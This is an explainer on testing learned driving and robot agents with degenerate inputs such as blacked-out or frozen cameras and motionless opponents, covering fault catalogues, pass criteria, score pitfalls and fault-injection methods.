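# Testing learned agents with failed sensors, inactive opponents and other degenerate inputs, and why test suites leave them out

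## What degenerate inputs are and why average scores hide them

Many driving systems, robot arms and game-playing programs now learn how to respond to their inputs from recorded examples or trial and error, rather than following rules written by hand. Their developers then measure how often they succeed under ordinary conditions. Testing with degenerate inputs means running the same system when part of its input no longer changes, as when the camera delivers a black picture, a speed reading sticks at one value, or the opponent in a game does nothing. A system with an excellent score under ordinary conditions can fail such a test completely, and that score is almost no help in predicting the failure.

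### Agents and the data they learn from

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which the agent keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has received so far, and a rule called the policy turns that state into an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its state before choosing again. A learned agent gets its policy from data or from trial and error.

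An observation is only what reaches the agent, so a camera failure changes the observation without changing the street. Because the agent's internal state carries over from one step to the next, a few seconds of bad images can still affect its actions after the camera recovers.

The training distribution is the range of situations that the training data came from, together with how often each one occurred. An out-of-distribution input is, loosely, one unlike those in training. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition. Their example is a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. They add that even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a model can predict badly on rare inputs because it saw too few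 of them. So a handful of black frames from a dead camera among millions of training images doesn't settle whether the agent can cope with one. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) state in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a trained policy gives no assurance of appropriate behaviour in conditions outside the training distribution.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the agent receives recorded data, and the tester compares its outputs with what a human or an expert program did at the time. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, the agent's actions have no effect on what comes next. In a closed-loop test, each scene depends on the agent's earlier actions, including its mistakes. For safety, testers mostly run closed-loop driving tests in simulators.

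Suppose a driving model steers slightly too far left at every step. In the open-loop test, each recorded frame shows the car back in the middle of its lane, so the model repeats the same small mistake and scores quite well. The mistakes add up in the closed-loop test, and the car leaves the road.

The two kinds of score can therefore disagree badly. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant relation across seven driving models between closed-loop driving scores and an older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A newer open-loop score, which counts collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores across eight models, though some models still ranked differently on the two scores. These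 samples are small, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also gives a structural reason to expect disagreement: open-loop testing scores a policy in situations the expert got into, while closed-loop testing scores it in situations that result from its own actions.

That difference is largest when the camera is dead. The important behavior is how the car drives in the seconds after the picture disappears. A recording cannot show this, because someone who could see was still driving the recorded car.

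### What counts as degenerate

A degenerate input has lost most or all of its normal information or activity. The loss can occur in a sensor, another agent or a message between programs.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) gives a clear example of a degenerate sensor input. A simulated robot works from two cameras, one watching the scene and one on its wrist. The test sets every pixel from one camera to zero and leaves the other camera's image and the instruction unchanged.

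The simplest degenerate input involving another agent is an opponent that stands still. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that Pong-playing agents do worse against such an opponent.

An example of a software message is the target point, a pair of coordinates that many driving models receive from a route planner to show where the route leads. If the planner hangs and the model keeps receiving the planner's last point, the message still has the right format and a plausible value, but it soon contains no useful information about the route.

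That same message can also go wrong without being degenerate. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that the planner in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop driving benchmark, supplied target points quite unlike those in the training data. In training, the point lay a median of 4.94 metres ahead of the car and moved smoothly. In the benchmark, it lay roughly ten times farther away and jumped by tens of metres. The benchmark's points were still informative, but using a planner closer to the training data raised the driving scores of two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, by six to seven points out of 100. Degenerate inputs are usually out-of-distribution, but many out-of-distribution inputs, like these target points, are not degenerate.

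*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates changes to what the agent observes from changes to how the environment behaves. The black picture from a dead camera is a change to the observations. A motionless opponent is a change to the environment, at least if the other player counts as part of it. The agent still observes the game accurately, but the opponent no longer does the things the agent learned to respond to.

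Whether a sensor reading is degenerate depends on what a working sensor would have delivered at that moment, so one cannot always recognise a degenerate input by looking at it. A working camera delivers a black picture in an unlit garage, and a parked car's camera may deliver nearly identical frames for an hour.

Degenerate inputs differ from mild noise, though people often confuse the two. The usual test adds random noise that is independent from one moment to the next, so the original information can still be recovered. Averaging 100 noisy frames of a still scene cuts the noise to a tenth, but averaging 100 copies of a frozen picture just gives the same picture. Nasvytis and colleagues similarly criticize test sets built on random noise, because a smudge on a lens produces a run of systematic errors rather than scattered misreadings. Passing a noise test is therefore little evidence that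 an agent can handle a frozen picture or a smudged lens.

Degenerate inputs also differ from adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a sample whose classification an attacker can change to any class they choose, often by altering it very slightly. In the typical image case, a person still recognises what the altered picture shows. A blackout, by contrast, is an enormous change that a person would notice at once and that nobody has optimised against the model. An attacker could also create a degenerate input by putting tape over a camera, but there would be no particular reason to expect defences built against tiny, carefully chosen changes to help.

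Some situations are normal but hard. The driving literature tends to group these with sensor faults under the name "corner cases". The table in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), for instance, includes a dead pixel and a broken lens as well as a person breaking a traffic rule. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) separates the two. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is risky but known. The training data may well contain such scenes, and the difficulty lies in the short time to react and in knowing to slow down beforehand. The paper defines a corner case as an input to which the training data give a probability near zero, so such inputs stop being corner cases once developers add them to the training set. Training may also teach the agent what to do when a camera is dead, but it can't restore the missing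 picture. A hard situation can gradually become a degenerate input, as when fog thickens until the camera shows uniform white.

### Fault, error and failure

Vehicle engineers describe how a defect leads to a dangerous event using terms from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard on malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) restates three of these terms before cataloguing faults of cameras, lidar and radar. A fault is an abnormal condition that could make a component or system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a value or condition that the system computed, observed or measured and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

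Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary truck.

- **Fault:** a bug stops the camera's software from refreshing its picture, so it sends the same frame over and over.
- **Error:** two seconds later the picture still shows the truck 60 metres away. The car has covered 40 metres in the meantime, and the true distance is 20.
- **Failure:** the car, which would have begun to brake at 40 metres, has not begun. Hard braking from this speed takes about 25 metres, so it can no longer stop in time.

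A fault doesn't always cause an error, and an error doesn't always cause a failure. If the car had been waiting at a red light with nothing moving in front of it, the frozen picture would have matched the real scene, so the fault would not yet have caused an error. If a radar had measured the true distance and triggered the brakes, there would have been an error, but the car would not have failed. This matters for fault injection, the practice of deliberately putting a fault into a system to see how it responds, because freezing the camera of a stationary car in an empty street injects a fault but tests almost nothing.

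Unforeseen operating conditions can also cause errors without any fault, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for safety-analysis software. Failures can be permanent or transient under the definition in CCAM Taxonomy's *Failure* (2025), an EU-funded glossary entry based on the ISO definition, so a camera that comes back after three seconds has still failed.

The stuck picture is already a failure of the camera, but at the level of the whole car it is a fault that the rest of the system may or may not tolerate.

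Much of the research literature uses "fault" more loosely than the standard does. Possenti and colleagues explicitly extend it to outside conditions such as glare and fog, which spoil the picture while the camera works as built. Strictly, those conditions belong to a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that are not good enough rather than systems that malfunction. A policy that steers badly on a black picture arguably has that kind of insufficiency too, since the computer running it works properly. A motionless opponent is not a fault in either sense, though a tester can inject one in much the same way.

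### What an average does to a rare failure

Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of normal episodes, an episode being one run of the task from start to finish, and in 0% of episodes with a dead camera. Suppose also that one episode in 1,000 has a dead camera. Its overall success rate is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.98901

or 98.9%, against 99.0% if cameras never died. In a million trips that is still 1,000 trips with a dead camera, and the agent fails on every one of them. Those trips sit among 9,990 failures of the ordinary kind, so even someone who read through the whole list of failures would find a dead camera in only about one in eleven.

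More generally, if a condition occurs in a share *p* of episodes, it lowers the overall success rate by *p* times the gap between the agent's normal success rate and its success rate under that condition. The gap is at most 1, so the drop is at most *p*. A condition that occurs once in 1,000 episodes therefore lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the agent fails every time it occurs.

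A test of realistic size also can't reliably detect a fall that small. Over 1,000 episodes, chance moves a 99% success rate by about 0.3 points in either direction, three times the size of the fall. A random sample of 1,000 episodes also has a 37% chance of including no dead camera, and a sample of 220, the number of routes in Bench2Drive, has an 80% chance.

Ranking agents by average score can also favor the wrong one. A rival might succeed in 98.8% of normal episodes and handle every dead camera correctly, say by stopping safely. Its overall rate is 98.8%, so it ranks below the first agent. The average weights all failures equally, and by that measure the rival is worse, with 11,988 failures in a million trips against the first agent's 10,990. But ordinary failures include missed turns and late arrivals, and a car driving on blind is worse than those. If a dead-camera failure counts at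 least twice as much as an ordinary one, the rival is the better agent.

The average score also depends on how often the failure occurs, which can change. If a bad batch of connectors raised the rate of dead cameras from one trip in 1,000 to one in 20, the first agent's success rate would drop to about 94% with no change to the agent. Reporting its success rate separately for trips with a working camera (99%) and without one (0%) would have revealed the problem from the start.

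Average scores can hide failures on rare inputs during training as well as testing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model can get a high average score by being approximately right only on the inputs that make up most of the distribution. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes moved to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. Testing it on more pictures with the original arrangement could not have exposed this, however many were used.

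The problem is plainer in driving scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a baseline that ignores every sensor, holds a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive it scored 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. The score therefore barely separates a model that uses its cameras from a program that ignores them, although ten routes is a small sample and the result does not prove that either model neglects its cameras. Open-loop scores have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best models of its day on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives.

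A black picture is easy to make, and a motionless opponent is easier to program than a good one. The remaining questions are how to test an agent on such inputs so that the result is informative, and why developers so often leave these tests out.

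## Choosing which failures to test and what counts as passing

Before running any test, the tester has to decide which faults to try and what the agent must do to pass.

### Listing the faults

Possenti and colleagues offer a starting list of faults to test in vehicles. They sort the faults of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into five categories by root cause. Hardware faults are damage or ageing in the sensor, and environmental faults come from weather, dirt, light or radio interference. Calibration faults are errors in the values that describe where a sensor points and how it forms its picture. Software faults arise in the sensor's built-in programs, before the data reach the agent. What they call synergistic faults come from two causes acting together.

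The table gives one example for each category and sensor. The numbers show how many ways the free software toolkit can imitate such faults.

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens (15) | Weakening laser, shorter range (8) | Receiver amplifier loses strength (3) |
| Environmental | Condensation on the lens (13) | Fog scatters the pulses (10) | Indirect echoes create ghost targets (11) |
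| Calibration | Wrong colour balance (4) | Sensor knocked out of alignment (2) | Beam points to one side (3) |
| Software | Last frame repeats (6) | Filter discards a band of distances (4) | List of targets is out of date (6) |
| Combined | Cracked lens with condensation (3) | Faulty scanner in fog (3) | Heat-warped housing with ghost echoes (3) |
| Total | 41 | 27 | 26 |

Each of the 94 routines alters recorded sensor data to imitate the symptom of a fault. If the fault can vary in severity, the tester can set it to mild, moderate, severe or extreme. For delayed camera frames, these levels are delays of one, two, four and eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second. The routine for a frozen camera has no levels because that fault doesn't vary in severity.

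The toolkit applies faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. The tester can write the schedule or have the toolkit generate one at random. A fault that worsens slowly in reality, such as the ageing of a laser, can increase from mild to extreme. For every altered frame, a log records the fault, its category, the part of the sensor where it arose, its severity, the burst and the random seeds. Other testers can use the log to recreate the same frames and to compare the timing of the agent's behaviour with the start of the fault.

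The severity levels are the weak point because Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated them against damaged sensors. They advise reading the results as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures. "Severe" fog and a "severe" lens crack may not be equally bad, so a pass at "severe" means little until someone checks what that setting does to the image.

Sorting failures by root cause suits safety engineers, who need to know what to repair, but the agent receives only the symptom. A broken shutter, an electrical overload and water in the housing can all produce the same black picture, so one test can cover all three. One cause can also produce different symptoms. When a sensor's driver software crashes and the data stop, the toolkit repeats the last good frame for a camera but delivers an empty scan for lidar and radar. On a real car, the result depends on the software between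 the camera and the agent, so the tester has to find out whether it passes on a black frame, an old frame or nothing.

### How quickly the settings multiply

To turn a fault into a test, the tester must also choose its onset, duration and severity, and how many faults occur at once. Onset includes how suddenly the fault appears and what the agent is doing at the time. Duration can range from a single lost frame to the rest of the trip, and an agent that copes with half a second without a camera image may not cope with ten seconds.

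With one fault at a time, 94 routines at four severities give

94 × 4 = 376 settings.

For two faults at once, there are 94 × 93 / 2 = 4,371 pairs of different routines. Each fault in a pair can have any of four severities, which makes 16 combinations per pair:

4,371 × 16 = 69,936 settings.

Both figures are upper limits, because faults like the frozen camera have no severity levels. About two-thirds of the pairs combine faults in different sensors. The rest combine two faults in the same sensor and need extra code, because the toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame.

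Testing five starting points and four durations multiplies each figure by 20, to 7,520 runs with single faults and about 1.4 million with pairs. At one minute per run on one simulator, the single faults take about five days and the pairs take two years and eight months. These totals include only one run per setting, which is too few to measure a failure rate.

### Cutting the list

Engineers often shorten such lists with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways each component can fail, identify the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by risk, and act on the worst. Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences.

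Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, worked through a car's front camera this way, from the lens to the image processor. They could not rank the failures because they had no reference data for credible risk ratings. For their experiments on object-detection software, they instead shortened the list by merging failures that look alike, such as a blurred lens and a broken vibration damper. They also dropped two failures they believed to be very rare, several with no single definite effect, and one that affects only wide-angle lenses. This left 130 settings.

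They also dropped every failure in which the camera sends no image. That choice is understandable for an object detector, which has nothing to work on without an image, but a car still has to do something when the images stop arriving. Anyone reusing the list for a driving agent should put those failures back.

Ranking faults by probability times harm is unreliable when data on their frequency are missing. Suppose dirt on the lens affects one trip in ten and does one unit of harm, while a blackout affects one trip in 10,000 and does 1,000 units. Both score 0.1. But a guess about so rare an event can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and correcting it would move the blackout far above the dirt or far below it. A tester who lacks good frequency data should therefore rank by severity first and keep any fault that could plausibly kill someone, however rare it seems.

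Severity in this sense describes the dangerous event on the road and has little to do with the toolkit's four levels. ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily those involved could avoid the harm. The same fault, such as a black camera image, therefore gets a different rating in a car park than in front of a school.

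Field records, such as repair logs, warranty returns and incident reports, can supply the missing frequencies. They are better for adding faults to the list than for removing them, because they can miss brief faults. A camera that fails permanently will appear in the repair logs, but the only record of one that freezes for two seconds and recovers may be a complaint about late braking.

How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to which failures can be left out of the tests. Ceccarelli and Secci found that scratches and dirt made little difference to most of the detectors. Removing the colour, which would hardly trouble a human driver, cut the average precision of all four single-camera detectors from between 86% and 89% to below 10%. (Average precision measures how completely and correctly a detector finds the objects in a set of pictures.) Trying each fault individually on recorded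 images is quick and will catch surprises like this before the tester commits to more demanding driving runs.

A test suite should also keep at least one middle level of each fault alongside the extreme one, because an agent that passes at the extreme may still fail at a milder level. Ceccarelli and Secci point out that software can easily detect an entirely black picture, whereas a very dark one may go undetected and still be too poor to drive by.

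The best reason to keep a pair of failures is that they share a cause. Possenti and colleagues note that designers of systems that combine several sensors often assume the sensors degrade independently. That assumption fails when two cameras share a power supply, or when a cold morning fogs every lens. The tester will probably learn more from a few dozen such pairs than from a random sample from the 69,936.

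### Finishing the task or keeping up the score

In software testing, an "oracle" is the rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The automated driving industry has no standard oracle. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies, who described measures including collisions, success rates, human interventions and comfort. Important gaps remained in deciding when the evidence was comprehensive and convincing enough.

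The simplest rule is that the agent must finish its task. This suits faults that ought to make no difference, such as one dead pixel or the loss of one of two overlapping cameras. It works badly for a blackout, because the agent can pass by luck. Ceccarelli and Secci fed faulty pictures to a driving agent in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 150 runs for each fault. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision. Some runs with an entirely black picture succeeded on straight roads because the car drove ahead and nothing was in the way. In a few runs with other faults, the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never set off again, which counted as a failure. Routes with bends and obstacles remove most of the lucky passes.

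Another rule requires the agent to keep a stated share of its normal performance, say 90%. This makes sense for faults that vary in severity and for tasks where stopping is not an acceptable response, such as estimating a patient's heart rate. But the rule can favour a poor agent, which has less performance to lose. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) used ten kinds of sensor fault to test models that estimate one quantity from sensors measuring others. It divided each model's average error under faults by its error on clean data. ModernTCN, the most accurate model on clean data, had the worst ratio, 2.11. PatchTSMixer, one of the least accurate, had a much better ratio of 1.40. Yet ModernTCN's errors under faults were still smaller overall, so a tester choosing between the two by ratio would have picked the worse model.

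An average over many faults can also hide very poor performance under one of them. In the same benchmark, faults raised the XGBoost model's error in estimating tyre temperature by only 19% on average. But even at the lowest severity, at least one fault in one sensor made the model no better than always guessing the average from the training data. Brandt and colleagues therefore report the severity at which this first happens alongside the averages. A passing rule based on shares also needs a fixed minimum, which the agent should have to meet for each fault separately.

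For driving agents, the score itself may be faulty. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that the score in CARLA's public contest rewarded agents for stopping early. The score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that started at 1 and shrank with each infraction. Suppose an agent commits one infraction per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, and each infraction multiplies the factor by 0.7. The agent scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 if it drives the whole route, but 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3 if it stops after three kilometres.

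Under the contest's old score, a sensor blackout could appear to improve an agent just because the car stopped sooner. The contest has since changed its penalty to favour finishing, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score to avoid the problem on long routes.

Tests with an inactive opponent need a different passing rule. The agent has no reason to stop, so it should score as well as it normally does, provided that people find the changed game no harder.

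### Safety rules, safe stops and fault reports

A tester can also write down what must never happen. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, took such rules from the documentation of two robots. One rule limits the speed, effort and position of the joint that raises the torso of Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot. The researchers put extreme values into the robots' messages and compared their rules with a common automatic check that detects only software crashes. The crash check caught 44% of the rule-breaking tests on a research robot's path planner and 6% on Fetch.

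Safety rules belong in every fault test, but people are bad at writing complete lists of them, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that never moves will also break hardly any of these rules. Physical harm needs its own measures, such as contact force.

If a car loses its only forward view, stopping may be the right response. SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition and defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). Reaching this condition is the natural pass criterion when a fault removes something the agent needs in order to drive.

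The same paper points out that a car can reach a minimal risk condition and still not be in a safe state, if the remaining risk is higher than people accept. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), the concept rests on the assumption that less motion means less risk. A car that stops on a level crossing is an obvious exception. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that the manoeuvre itself might cause a collision when other road users don't follow the rules. Even a stop on the hard shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes, so *Automated vehicles* (2026) recommends ending it as quickly as possible. A useful criterion therefore has to specify, on top of any legal requirements, where the car may stop, how hard it may brake and what should happen next.

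An agent that stops at every opportunity would pass every test that only requires it to stop when the camera fails. To catch this, testers can run the same scenes with the camera working and fail the agent if it stops without a reason.

The agent might instead only have to report that its input is unusable, which is enough when something else, such as a backup system or a human operator, can act on the report. Brandt and colleagues, for example, assumed a reliable fault detector and replaced the faulty sensor's reading with its training average. Average error then rose by only about 3% for a model trained with randomly missing sensors.

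A test that requires the agent to report a fault needs a time limit and a check on what the car does next, because a report is of little use if it comes too late or if the car drives on regardless. The test also needs control runs in which nothing is wrong, since an agent could otherwise pass by reporting a fault all the time. Some of those controls should look like faults, for example a working camera on an unlit road.

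### A worked specification: the front camera goes black at 50 km/h

The numbers in the following example specification are plausible for a simulated city street but do not come from any standard. The car is driverless and has one front camera. Its radar, side cameras and map are working.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Fault | Every pixel from the front camera is zero. Frames still arrive on time, and all other sensors work. |
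| Onset | From one frame to the next, at a fixed point on the road, after five seconds at a steady 50 km/h |
| Duration | Either 0.5 seconds or the rest of the run |
| Scenes | Van: a stationary van 60 m ahead. Bend: a curve that begins 30 m ahead. Follower: a clear straight road, with another car 1.5 seconds behind. |
| Allowed response to 0.5 seconds | Stay in lane, slow down if necessary, and drive normally once the picture returns |
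| Allowed response to a lasting blackout | Report the fault within 1 second, stop in lane within 6 seconds and 50 m, switch on the hazard lights and stay there |
| Braking limit | 4 m/s² |
| Measurements | Times of the report and of standstill, stopping distance, hardest braking, position in lane, hazard lights, any contact. All come from the simulator, because the car's own estimates may be wrong. |
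| Control runs | The same scenes with a working camera, 100 by day and 100 by night for each |
| Pass threshold | 100 runs for each scene and duration. No contact and no lane departure in any run; at least 98 of each 100 meet every other limit. No false fault report and no needless stop in the 600 control runs. |

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres every second. If it takes one second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 13.9 metres before braking and 32.2 metres while braking, and stops after about 46 metres and 5.6 seconds. The limits therefore allow fairly gentle braking and leave at least ten metres in front of the van.

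The braking limit protects the car behind, which follows 21 metres back. If its driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², that car needs 38 metres to stop. It has 45 metres if the car in front also brakes at 4 m/s², but only 33 metres if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s².

Each scene reveals a different driving error. A car that reacts too slowly hits the van. One that brakes with the wheel held straight leaves its lane in the bend, even though it saw the curve before the picture went black and still has its map and side cameras. A car that abandons its trip over a brief fault fails the half-second blackout. A car that always stops fails the control runs, and one that treats every dark picture as a dead camera fails those at night.

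Stopping in lane is defensible on a street like this one, but a motorway or tunnel would need its own specification. The sample is also modest, so even if all 300 runs with a lasting blackout end without contact, the true contact rate in these scenes could be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence).

The tester should set all these numbers before the first run. Otherwise, when an agent stops after 57 metres, three metres short of the van, the tester will be very tempted to move the limit to 58 so that the agent passes.

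## Where to inject a fault: recorded data, simulation or the running machine

To test how an agent handles a front camera that outputs only black images, a tester can insert those images into a recording, a simulator's camera, the messages that carry images between programs, or the live camera stream of a car on the road. The choice determines how much of the agent's behaviour the test can reveal and how much damage a failure can do.

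| Where the fault enters | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost and danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How far the agent's output changes on each frame | Everything that follows from the agent's own actions | Cheapest, no danger |
| Simulator | A whole run, including the crash | Real sensors and real computer timing | Moderate cost, no danger |
| Messages between programs | How one program's bad output affects the others | Faults inside a program that never reach a message | Little extra work, dangerous only if the machine moves |
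| The vehicle's computer, replaying recordings | Whether the software keeps up in real time | The consequences of the agent's actions | Needs the hardware, no danger |
| Live sensors on a moving vehicle | What the real machine does | Scenes too rare or too dangerous to stage | Slow, expensive and dangerous |

The rows overlap, since a tester can alter messages in a simulator, on a workbench or in a moving car.

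### Altering messages between programs

A robot's software usually consists of separate programs for tasks such as reading sensors and planning paths, which send each other messages. ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures), a Carnegie Mellon University project, put bad values into those messages. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues report on five years of using it on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air.

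An ASTAA test is a rule of the form "in every message of this type, between these two times, set this field to this value". The values come from a dictionary of inputs known to cause failures, such as infinity, numbers far out of range and NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero). All other messages pass through unchanged, because a robot that receives only bad messages never starts properly, and its control loops need continuous feedback. Of 133 bugs that the team could classify this way, 74 appeared only when normal messages came before or after the bad one. One vehicle could exceed its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit.

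During the tests, a monitor checked safety rules, such as the rule that the robot must not move while its emergency stop is on. The team analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. About 69% caused a crash or a hang, but some of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that had them, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or a hang.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, sorts the bugs that ASTAA found into mishandled numbers, arrays of the wrong size, clock problems (including old data that the software should have rejected) and lists that change while a program is using them. NaN is especially dangerous because any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. One robot kept accelerating when its speed was NaN, because its check for whether the speed was above the limit always came out false.

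A single bad value in a single field was enough to trigger 42% of these bugs. Hutchison and colleagues judged that simple checks on individual values would have prevented 58 bugs, and checks that related values agree would have prevented another 40. The remaining 14 needed something else. They advise developers to check all incoming data, make modules report errors instead of silently restarting, and keep logs that they can replay. The developers of one robot dismissed a bug report about an impossible arm angle as implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident, and the arm seriously damaged an expensive tool.

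ASTAA's results come mostly from prototypes, and the team did not compare it with other test methods. Its remedies also do little against degenerate camera input. Zero is a valid pixel value, so a black picture passes every check on individual values, and so does a frozen one unless the software checks its timestamp. The ASTAA team often left timestamps alone, because altering them usually made the software reject the message. A freeze test that keeps the old timestamp shows whether the software rejects stale data. To test what the policy does with an old picture, the tester gives it a new timestamp.

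Testing one module by itself is much faster than running the whole robot, but a crash that no outside input can cause may not matter. RIOT, ASTAA's successor, therefore starts from a module's crash and works back to an input that could trigger it. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues apply it to the Husky, a wheeled robot. The Husky's route-planning module crashed when the product of two numbers in a map update was negative or very large. RIOT found that ordinary-looking destinations in one narrow strip of the map produced such numbers. Random testing would have needed about 60,000 attempts for a 90% chance of hitting that strip. The demonstration is a little artificial because the Husky's original code ignores these map updates, and the researchers had to modify it to use them.

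### Simulators

A simulator makes closed-loop fault tests possible. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injected faults into an imitation-trained driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The tool can corrupt sensor data, flip bits in the hardware, delay or drop messages, and add noise to the neural network's weights. In early results, traffic violations per kilometre rose markedly when the car carried out its commands up to 30 frames late. This is unsurprising, because 30 frames is two seconds at 15 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. AVFI also measures the time between the fault and the first violation, which is more useful because it shows how long a backup system has to step in. CarFASE is another tool for injecting repeatable sensor faults into simulated driving.

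Current simulator tests often use ASTAA's approach of intercepting messages. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university racing team renames each message channel. A fault module listens to the renamed channels and republishes everything under the original names, so the other programs need no changes. The module can delay messages, stop them, add an offset or noise, or repeat one value for a set number of messages (a freeze). *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to corrupt, delay or drop camera and lidar messages.

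In one simulated overtake, the racing car approached a slower car at 270 km/h and lost all its satellite and optical sensor data. At the same time, the fault module delayed its motion sensor data and its lidar-based position estimate by 100 milliseconds. The car wobbled but completed the pass and stopped safely. When the module delayed the position estimate by 500 milliseconds instead, the car hit the other car and left the track. The team also recreated a sensor dropout that had stopped its real car in a 2024 race, and found that the car could have driven on for a while before its safety limit forced a stop.

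These simulations run up to three times faster than real time, and the team runs some automatically whenever someone proposes a change to the code. But the simulator does not generate camera or lidar data, so the team can use it to test a lost position reading but not a black camera image.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inject errors one step later, into the list of surrounding vehicles that the perception software passes to the controller. They consider such tests too risky for real traffic. In 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction, about half with an injected error, five kinds of error significantly increased the odds of a collision: missed vehicles, a blind region, vehicles seen at the wrong angle, phantom vehicles, and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds. Errors in the other vehicles' distance from the junction reduced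 the safety margin but did not significantly increase the odds.

This method works with any sensor, but it assumes how a sensor fault affects detection. A tester can use it to find out what happens when the controller misses a vehicle, but not whether a black camera image would make it miss one. The method also needs a list of vehicles to corrupt, and an end-to-end model, which turns pictures directly into steering, may not have one.

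### The vehicle's own computer

A simulator can pause until slow software catches up, which hides timing problems. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on the kind of computer used in a vehicle, while a simulator on a second machine supplies the images and receives the commands.

In *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a driving system on such a test bench completed 97% of its overtaking runs when 1% of camera frames were lost, and 55% when 10% were lost. When it only had to follow another car, the same losses reduced its success rate from 99.6% to 94%, so a tester who had tried only car-following would have called the fault mild. Flipped bits did the most harm in the control module, whose output goes straight to the steering and brakes, and the least in perception.

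The bench costs less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. Time is the bigger constraint, since each run takes 12 minutes including setup and 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Yuan and Kurdahi use a language model to write the fault scenarios. They estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type, but it doesn't shorten the runs.

Some researchers also use "hardware-in-the-loop" to mean replaying recordings on the vehicle's computer. This tests whether the software is fast enough, but it is still open-loop.

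### A real car on a real street

Koopman points out that testing on public roads is expensive and potentially dangerous, and that a safety driver may not react in time if the car suddenly swerves into oncoming traffic. Closed courses are safer but also expensive. Few researchers have therefore injected faults into a full-size car while it was driving itself.

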